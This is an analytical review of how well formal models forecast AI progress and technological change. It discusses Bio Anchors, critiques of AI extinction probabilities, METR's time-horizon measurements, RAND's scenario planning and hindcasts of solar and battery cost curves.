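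Modellers usually find such numbers with a sensitivity analysis, changing each input to see how far the result moves. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and let readers change them. However, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research noticed that the model used single values for how fast algorithms improved and how fast computation got cheaper. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

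Nostalgebraist's argument is a good reason not to trust a model just because it is long or has many inputs. It is a weaker argument against equations in general, since correcting the one bad estimate would have brought the Bio Anchors date close to what forecasters believed six years later. The argument also applies to simple models such as Kokotajlo's uplift calculation, whose three inputs are all partly guesses.

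### Probabilities of catastrophe

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that there are only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do. Choosing a different set of past drivers might change an insurer's estimate by 20%, which is accurate enough for setting prices. AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution instead. Kapoor and Narayanan think these cases are uninformative about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

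Reasoning from theory works for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often impacts larger than any yet seen will occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and government. In Kapoor and Narayanan's view, the assumption that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain is far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation.

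That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and experts' judgements can differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecasting expert gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasting experts gave a figure too close to zero to see on a graph of the results.

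A track record, which normally helps people decide whom to trust, hardly tests estimates of very small probabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. This forecaster would overstate the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster by a factor of 10,000. But the two give different answers for only 1% of events, and their scores differ little even on those. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, the better forecaster leads by an average of roughly 0.0001 points per forecast. Luck shifts the average score over *N* forecasts by about √(0.1 ÷ *N*), so it takes on the order of 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart.

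This argument is strong against relying on anyone's estimate of a tiny risk, but much weaker against forecasts of when AI will reach some ability. Those forecasts usually give probabilities between 10 and 90%, a range in which a few hundred results would be enough to expose serious errors. Kapoor and Narayanan consider milestone forecasts more achievable, and accept that success in forecasting some milestones is evidence of skill in forecasting others.

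Kapoor and Narayanan's main complaint about milestone forecasts is that the milestones can mean too little. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by results in graduate-level exams, which they thought were weak evidence of whether AI could replace workers.

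They also wrote that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. A reader replied that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reply seems right, because without a reliable estimate of the risk, it is as hard to justify saying that a policy raises it as saying that a policy lowers it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter a great deal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and both of those transformed society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Bommasani expect abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they still think that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society.

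Kapoor and colleagues also doubt the account of progress behind most forecasts of self-improving AI. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks with easily checked answers, and AI has improved rapidly at these. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. In their first experiments, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. They will lose one of their main reasons for doubting the forecasts if the gap closes, but modellers will have to include the gap if it persists.

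### Weather and the logistic map

The sceptics' first premise has some support. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because few forces matter and the laws of motion don't change. But weather forecasts count against the premise, because forecasters predict temperature and rain well several days ahead even though the atmosphere is neither simple nor stable. Sunlight, oceans, mountains and clouds all affect one another, and conditions can change within hours.

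Weather forecasters can do this because they know the physical laws that govern moving air and heat. Satellites, balloons and ground stations measure the starting conditions, and a computer applies the laws to millions of points around the planet. Forecasters can check their predictions against each day's weather, so they quickly find and correct recurring errors. Small mistakes in the starting conditions still double in roughly two days, so nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month.

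Forecasts can also fail for simple and stable systems. The logistic map is a rule that takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The rule has one variable and never changes. Suppose the true starting value is 0.300000 and a forecaster measures it as 0.300001.

| Step | True value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
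| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

The forecast is accurate for ten steps and useless after 20, even though the forecaster knows the rule exactly. If *x* = sin²θ, then 4*x*(1 − *x*) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it. Twenty doublings multiply the error by about a million. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only ten steps.

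Even here, some quantities are easy to forecast. From almost any starting value, about half of the numbers in a long series are above 0.5 and about a fifth are above 0.9. Likewise, no one can forecast the temperature in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

How simple a system is therefore matters less than whether the forecast meets more specific conditions:

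- The modeller knows the laws that govern the system, or has a long and steady record of its behaviour.
- Small errors grow slowly compared with the period of the forecast.
- Results arrive often enough for the modeller to find and correct mistakes.
- The forecast is for a total or average with many separate causes.
- The system does not react to the forecast.

A forecast can succeed without meeting all of these conditions. For example, tomorrow's temperature in one town is not an average over many places, but forecasters can still predict it because they understand the physics and can check their forecasts against the result every day.

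When these conditions fail, forecasting without equations also suffers, because someone who names a year by intuition has no better laws or longer records to work from. To conclude that equations add little, sceptics would also have to show that unaided judgement handles a complicated, changing system about as well as a model does. Yudkowsky doesn't claim this. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he advises forecasters who can't find a theory with narrower predictions to build a model that quantifies their uncertainty, and to remember that the numbers describe their own ignorance.

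### How far AI progress meets the conditions

AI research has no known laws comparable to the laws of motion. Modellers reply that overall trends can be steady even when their causes change. Chips, companies and training methods have all changed, but AI performance has continued to improve fairly predictably with training compute. Alexander counts only two breaks in the trends so far: training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons did so around 2024.

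If breaks come at random and at the observed rate of two in 16 years, a two-year forecast has about a 20% chance of running into one, and a ten-year forecast about a 70% chance. Two events are too few to estimate the rate well, but they suggest that trust in a trend should fall quickly the further ahead it is extended. Some technology cost curves have much longer records. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended Bio Anchors as the best method available, but trusted it less than models of COVID-19 or the climate, because it was less simple than the COVID-19 models and lacked the decades of expert work behind the climate models.

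How much an error grows depends on whether the model includes feedback. If AI ability grows at a fixed rate, a forecast that starts 10% too high will still be 10% too high in ten years. If better AI speeds up research, so that the growth rate rises in proportion to ability, the error grows too. In that case, an AI that starts at level 1 and initially grows at 10% a year reaches level 10 after nine years. A forecast that starts it at 1.1 instead, which is 10% too high, puts it at level 110 after nine years, 11 times the correct value.

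Modellers can point out that they mostly forecast dates, which are less sensitive to measurement error. In the same example, one curve shoots up without limit after 10 years and the other after 9.1, so the 10% error moves the date of the explosion by less than a year. This is a good answer if the feedback is as strong as the equation assumes. If the feedback is weaker, ability may never shoot up at all, and measuring today's AI more precisely won't show how strong the feedback is.

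AI modellers also get far fewer chances than weather forecasters to learn from mistakes. They can check time horizons, spending and uplift every few months, and the AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts after doing so. But these are only inputs to takeoff, which no one has yet observed. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. That record shouldn't persuade anyone, because the subjects are too different. Takeoff is more closely related to what modellers can already check, since it depends on the same quantities, but forecasting those quantities well is still only weak evidence that a modeller has the feedback right.

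The case for formal models is strongest when they forecast aggregates such as AI spending and the price of computation. These result from many separate decisions and inventions, so delays and breakthroughs partly cancel out. Cotra and Davidson both came close to the actual growth in spending and in computation per dollar. However, a few companies account for much of the spending, so a change of plan at one of them can noticeably change the total.

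Averaging helps less when forecasting milestones. Suppose that AI will eventually take over 100 kinds of programming task, each at a different time. The average date for the 100 tasks may be fairly predictable, because surprises on some tasks offset surprises on others. But the date of an Automated Coder depends on the last few tasks, and early progress on the others can't offset a delay on those. A model could therefore be right about computing power, spending and the average date, and still be wrong about the milestone by years.

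AI progress, unlike the weather, can also change in response to forecasts. Open Philanthropy, which had about $20 billion, asked for Bio Anchors because its funding decisions depended on when human-level AI would arrive. A forecast that it will arrive soon can attract investment that speeds up AI progress, or alarm governments into restricting AI. Economists face the same problem when people change their behaviour in response to a policy.

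Modellers deal with this by stating conditions, such as that nobody deliberately slows AI development, much as scientists estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. One reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay doubted that this could work for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Companies make their AI more controllable as a normal part of building a useful product, so it is hard to define a future in which nobody tries to reduce the risk. Conditions are easier to state for forecasts of dates, because people can at least describe a future without a deliberate slowdown. But if governments or companies slow down because a forecast gives an early date, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

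## Two middle views: projecting measured trends and planning across scenarios

Some forecasters agree that nobody knows the laws of AI progress but think its past rate is still informative, so they only extrapolate trends. METR's time-horizon research is the best-known example. Planners have to act before anyone knows whose forecast is right. In a 2026 review, RAND advises them to prepare for a range of dates instead of choosing one.

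### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Choosing which of four files is a shell script takes a person about 3 seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about 8 hours. The method has five steps:

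1. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.
2. Each AI attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
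3. For each AI, the researchers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to task length.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.
5. They plot these lengths against the AIs' release dates, on a scale where steady doubling makes a straight line.

The curve in the third step is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For an AI with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, the curve gives these values:

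| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

This AI's 80% horizon is only 12 minutes, and the gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, although both doubled about every seven months. The 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025.

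In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the measure, with 228 tasks. It more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least 8 hours, from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling times, in days, were:

| AIs included | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR didn't retest the three earliest AIs, so the top row of version 1.1 uses their old scores. The growth since 2023 looks faster mainly because the new tasks lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Progress seems to have sped up in 2024 under either set of tasks, but the size of the speed-up depends partly on which tasks METR chose.

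### Why METR fits only an exponential

Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential, which has only two parameters, a starting level and a growth rate. It accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon across 12 leading AIs. A curve with more parameters can fit the same points at least as closely, but it may do so by following random scatter, which can make its forecasts worse. Kwa and colleagues also considered a double exponential, which bends upwards and includes the plain exponential as a special case, but 12 points are too few to tell whether the extra bend is real.

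Kwa and colleagues also considered models in which growth varies randomly and can grow to infinity. These models give very wide forecasts, which they thought might be appropriate over long periods. But they discussed possible changes in the trend only in words, because modelling them numerically was outside their paper's scope.

This restraint is sensible, but a straight line isn't necessarily the most likely future. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four curve shapes, some steeper than exponential, fit the record equally well. Choosing the simplest one avoids assuming a bend, but the forecast will miss a bend if there is one.

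The best argument for extending the trend is that large errors in measuring today's AI barely affect the forecast. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month. At the growth rate Kwa and colleagues used for this example, AI would reach a one-month horizon in 4.8 years. Halving the estimate of o1's horizon would delay that date by only 0.6 years, while doubling the estimated doubling time would delay it by another 4.8 years. Forecasters therefore mostly need to know the growth rate, which they can estimate fairly well from horizons that range from seconds to hours, even when each measurement is poor.

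### Running out of hard tasks

By February 2026, METR was reporting that AI could do nearly everything in the enlarged set of tasks. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who created Bio Anchors and now works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her January prediction much too cautious but did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

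When few tasks are too hard for an AI, its estimated time horizon depends heavily on how researchers analyse the results. In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when the analyst counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a pass, even though this overstated its performance. The real failures on these easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised the estimated success rate on long tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut the horizon to about 7 hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of them.

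The task lengths are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The March note found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are often too high, so correcting for this would probably lower the horizons of the best AIs. The analyst roughly estimated a 30% reduction, but anything from no reduction to 60% was possible.

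METR's old chart ends in May 2026, the month it warned about horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. Extrapolating the trend will keep requiring new tasks like these, and timing people on each new set will take longer and cost more.

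### What an hour of human work measures

METR measures an AI's ability by how long tasks take people, but that time varies enormously from person to person. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer under 5 minutes and a contractor over an hour and a half, and the AIs failed it in all 30 attempts. Contractors' times predicted the AIs' results much better than maintainers' times did. A 2-hour horizon therefore means about 2 hours of work for a capable newcomer, which might be 10 or 20 minutes for someone who knows the project.

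Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI ability has this problem, because none has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If so, exponential growth in task length doesn't necessarily mean that ability is growing exponentially.

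In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Kwa replied to many of the criticisms. He accepts that horizons are imprecise and vary between kinds of work. For example, they are 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. He still defends the long-run growth rate. The longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even timing errors that grow or shrink with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much.

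That defence is strong for the period since 2019 but weaker for recent growth. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, pointed out that if the estimated lengths of long tasks are systematically wrong, METR could have misjudged the acceleration in 2025. The resulting error would probably be small. At one doubling every 89 days, the horizon doubles about eight times in two years. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are twice the true lengths, one of those doublings is false, and the true doubling time is about 100 days.

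### From tidy tasks to untidy work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can score. They involve no colleagues or rivals, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Kwa and colleagues tested whether these features matter by checking their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. For tasks of a given length, each extra kind of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points.

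Nevertheless, AI was improving just as quickly on the messier tasks. Among tasks under an hour long, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This suggests that AI reaches a given success rate later on messy work but improves at the same pace. But the average task scored only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so these results provide little evidence about work that messy.

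The November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AIs to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train AI heavily on problems with checkable answers, so AI could improve faster at those than at choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

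Records of real work now provide some evidence on speed as well as level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives its agents' estimated success on research tasks that staff handed to them:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on 4-to-8-hour tasks than they had on 2-to-4-hour tasks in March. So at success rates of around a quarter to a third, the length of task they could do had more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. However, Naam found that at an 80% success rate, task length grew far more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. After allowing for faulty tools and impossible requests, Naam put the 80% horizon at only about 16 minutes.

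Both findings can be true if AI's ability to complete long tasks some of the time is improving faster than its ability to complete short tasks reliably. Staff may also be handing over harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Trends measured on tidy tasks seem to show fairly well whether AI is getting better at real work, but they are a poor guide to how much of that work it can do unaided.

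### What horizon would mean full automation

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart does not mark the time horizon at which that would happen. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to one working month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees often become useful after about a month. They thought an AI that could do month-long software tasks might transform society, but they did not equate it with an AI that could do every job.

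An AI that completes each step of a ten-step project 80% of the time will finish the whole project without a mistake only about 11% of the time. Kwa says that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, more than METR had at all lengths combined in version 1.1. Even the 80% horizon is uncertain. METR's March note found that using other reasonable curves could double it for recent AIs, while the reanalysis that compared four growth curves estimated that it was about ten times too high.

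Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. A person who spends three years on a project gets feedback from a manager and colleagues throughout. Kwa says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do the project alone or only with the same feedback, because METR had no tasks that involved working with a person. In reply to the whole objection, he says the research was meant only to estimate the growth rate and when AI would reach a one-month horizon, and that estimating how much a given horizon would speed up research requires separate data on how people use AI.

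Simple extrapolation therefore offers a narrower but more defensible forecast than the structural models do. But Kwa and colleagues agreed with the structural modellers that feedback matters. In 2025, they expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and to shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon. The best AIs are now around the tens-of-hours level, and METR's November report on Anthropic suggests the speed-up may have begun. A trend line that ignores this feedback is therefore becoming less trustworthy just when the forecast matters most, and Kwa has since built a structural model too. METR also concedes to the sceptics that a few years of data can't reveal what causes progress or when the trend will change.

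### RAND's advice to plan for several futures

Sarma and colleagues reviewed surveys, prediction markets and formal models for RAND and concluded that the field is immature. Too few forecasts have resolved to test anyone's calibration. AI systems quickly master the tests meant to track their progress, and their training data sometimes includes the answers. Forecasters use a narrow set of methods, and no outsiders routinely check the influential forecasting models.

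The history of those models supports the last complaint. Davidson reused the training requirements from Bio Anchors, and METR describes Kwa's simpler model as based on the AI Futures Model. When such models agree, it's partly because they share assumptions. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to challenge the core assumptions and compare predictions with results, as happens in climate modelling. Their review is a broad survey rather than a systematic one. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised.

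They do find it informative that surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because survey respondents and traders see the same new AIs and can read the forecasting models.

Sarma and colleagues advise using forecasts to organise scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would be disastrous. They want governments to prepare for the early arrival of human-level AI in the same way. Agencies would write contingency plans now and name the events that should make them reconsider. Two suggested triggers are an AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

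Each policy would have its own trigger. Safety measures would depend on what AI can do, while help for workers could wait for visible effects on jobs. This is more practical than asking every department to agree on a date, but the triggers have to be measurable and early enough to leave time to act. Until November, METR's tests were unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, far short of a project lasting several weeks. Suppose a government waits until AI can complete two-week projects and needs new laws in force before AI can complete year-long ones. That 25-fold increase in project length would take 30 months at METR's long-run rate and 14 months at the rate since 2024. A law that takes three years to pass would come too late in either case.

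### Whether planners can do without probabilities

Planners with limited money can't prepare for everything, so they have to decide how much to spend on each scenario. Even calling a scenario "plausible" involves a rough judgment of its probability. Suppose an agency can afford only one of two programmes. The first would prevent $1 billion of damage if human-level AI arrives by 2030, and the second would prevent $400 million of damage if it arrives later. The first is the better choice if the probability of early arrival is above about 29%, so the agency can't choose sensibly without some view of that probability.

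But a rough estimate is often enough, as it is for a single cheap precaution. An agency that believes the probability is between 40% and 80% should fund the first programme. It could also look for a cheaper first step useful in both cases, and delay the rest until it knows more.

Sarma and colleagues see some use for probabilities. They accept that trends in computing power and investment have predictive value, and they treat forecasts as one input alongside a planner's aims and budget. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date would change if investment fell. This is a large concession to the modellers, because structural models are designed to answer such questions. But like the sceptics, they think dates are too uncertain for a plan to rely on a single one.

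## How well formal models have forecast technological change

Too few AI forecasts have reached their target dates to show how reliable their methods are. Other technologies have decades of recorded prices, which researchers can use for hindcasts, in which a model predicts later prices from earlier ones. These hindcasts test the sceptics' premise that formal models work only for simple and stable phenomena, because solar panel prices, for example, depend on inventions, raw materials, subsidies and competition, all of which change.

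### Moore's law and Wright's law

Most of these studies use one of two formulas. Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time, at a constant rate *r*:

cost after *t* years = starting cost × e^(−*rt*)

Theodore Wright proposed the other formula in 1936 after studying aeroplanes. In Wright's law, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made, and falls by a fixed fraction each time that total doubles:

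cost = starting cost × (total production ÷ starting production)^(−*w*)

*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* finds that the price of batteries, for example, fell by 28% with each doubling of total production, which makes *w* about 0.47. At that rate, a battery that costs $100 today would cost $72 after one doubling and $52 after two. Production grew by 60% a year, or about two-thirds of a doubling, so the price fell by about 20% a year.

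If production keeps growing at that rate, both laws forecast that the $100 battery will cost $11 after ten years. If total production grows by only 10% a year, Wright's law gives $64, while Moore's law still gives $11.

### Hindcasts on 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for predicting the cost of a technology. It tested them on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer, each with 10 to 39 years of annual data on cost and production. Starting from each possible year, the researchers used only earlier data to predict later costs, then compared the predictions with the actual costs. This produced 37,745 forecast errors.

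Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Adding variables didn't improve the forecasts. A formula that combined time with total production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the main comparison. Another formula, which used both annual and total production, did worse than Wright's law on long forecasts. They blame overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits chance patterns in the data that don't recur.

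Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, the researchers forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Moore's and Wright's laws performed so similarly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. When it does, we can't tell from the data whether costs fall because factories make more or because time passes. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast had a large error, the other's usually had a similar error in the same direction. AI forecasters face the same ambiguity because training compute has grown over time. If that growth slows, they will need to know whether progress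 depends on compute or on time.

### How errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong forecasts of a technology's cost are likely to be by treating progress as a random walk with drift. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year costs resume their usual decline from a higher level and don't return to the old trend line.

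A forecaster with *m* past yearly changes estimates the drift by averaging them, and extends it τ years ahead. If σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the forecast has two sources of error:

- Future shocks add up. Each has a variance of σ², so τ of them contribute τσ².
- The estimated drift is slightly wrong. An average of *m* changes has a variance of σ²/*m*. The forecaster applies the same mistake τ times, which multiplies its variance by τ² and contributes τ²σ²/*m*.

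Together they give:

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

With six past changes and a forecast six years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is σ²(6 + 36/6), or 12σ². Half of it comes from future shocks and half from error in the estimated drift. The table compares this with other cases, and its last column gives the size of a one-standard-deviation error, using Farmer and Lafond's σ of 0.15 for solar panels.

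| Past changes | Years ahead | Variance from shocks | Variance from drift | Typical error in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6σ² | 6σ² | factor of 1.7 |
| 6 | 24 | 24σ² | 96σ² | factor of 5.2 |
| 30 | 6 | 6σ² | 1.2σ² | factor of 1.5 |
| 30 | 24 | 24σ² | 19.2σ² | factor of 2.7 |

A short record makes long forecasts much less accurate but has little effect on short ones. In the second row, four-fifths of the variance comes from not knowing the drift. A short record also gives a poor estimate of σ. Relative to that estimate, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 1.67 for six changes.

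To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each from only five past changes. The errors grew with forecast length roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that shocks are correlated from year to year, so one unusually good year often follows another. Allowing for this raises the variance in the worked example from 12σ² to about 20σ², and the revised model matched the errors at almost every forecast length. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to fit these same errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be, although a single value had to fit all 20 forecast lengths.

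Longer records improved the forecasts about as much as expected if each technology's drift stays constant. The structural breaks in the data were too small or too rare to make the forecasts useless. Progress was slightly slower than predicted in the longest forecasts, though fewer technologies had enough data to test those forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond also made a real forecast of solar panel prices. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, a trend that gives about 30 cents in 2023 if it continues. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 price at 26 cents. The two papers use different years' dollars, but the forecast was clearly close.

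The hindcasts relied on information that a real forecaster wouldn't have. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount over their whole record, including the years being forecast. Crude oil and nuclear power were among the 13 they left out. Because this selection favored technologies that kept improving, the results probably understate the risk that a promising trend will stop.

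### Models against experts

Even an imperfect model may be worth using if people do worse without one. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and model-based forecasts of 2019 costs for nuclear power, solar panels, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser, which use electricity to make hydrogen (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*). The expert forecasts came from structured surveys, and the researchers produced the model-based ones by applying versions of Moore's and Wright's laws to the data available in various past years.

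The models forecast 2019 energy technology costs better than the experts did. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. But both approaches underestimated progress in five of the six, probably because new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector.

That shared cause also means the six technologies aren't six independent tests. No forecast looked more than ten years ahead, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

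Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) also report, in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, that reviews of experts' past forecasts often find them inaccurate and seriously overconfident. Forecasts for electric trucks predicted that battery prices would reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that level in 2024, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*. Experts can also be too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

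Experts may be more useful when they rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much customisation they need. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* uses such ratings to project costs for new technologies, which have too little data for a reliable trend. Researchers look up how quickly costs fell for older technologies with similar ratings. In checks on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. Three technologies are a small test, but the method separates expert judgement from cost data, so others can check each one.

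### Where elaborate energy models went wrong

Structural models have a worse record on solar power than Moore's and Wright's laws, which only extend trends. Governments and climate scientists compare climate policies using structural models called integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the energy system together. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a fall of 23%, while the actual rate amounts to 80%.

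The modellers intended these results as projections, not forecasts, but the reason they were so far off is still instructive. Many of the models contain Wright's law, so cheaper solar panels lead people to install more of them, which makes panels cheaper again. Small errors in such a loop can grow quickly, and without limits, solar power may replace the model's whole energy system implausibly fast. Modellers therefore limited how quickly people could install solar power and set a minimum for its cost. They had little evidence for these numbers, and actual costs repeatedly fell below the minimums.

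Models of AI progress that include feedback also rely on guessed parameters for the strength of the feedback. In the energy models, the guesses mostly made the forecast progress too slow. For AI, they could make it too slow or too fast.

Way and colleagues used Wright's law without cost floors and added error ranges like Farmer and Lafond's. In their hindcasts for solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% range. Electrolysers had a short and volatile record, so forecasts for them were less accurate and had wider ranges. *The structure of technological learning* also finds that, for electrolysers, different defensible versions of Wright's law give materially different projections even when costs fall by the same percentage per doubling.

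These hindcasts were also easier than real forecasts, because Way and colleagues gave the model actual production figures for the later years. They tested whether costs would follow production, but a forecaster in 2010 would also have had to predict how fast production would grow. At least one real forecast passed this harder test. According to Way and colleagues, a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs based on Wright's law was far more accurate than any of the energy models' projections from that time.

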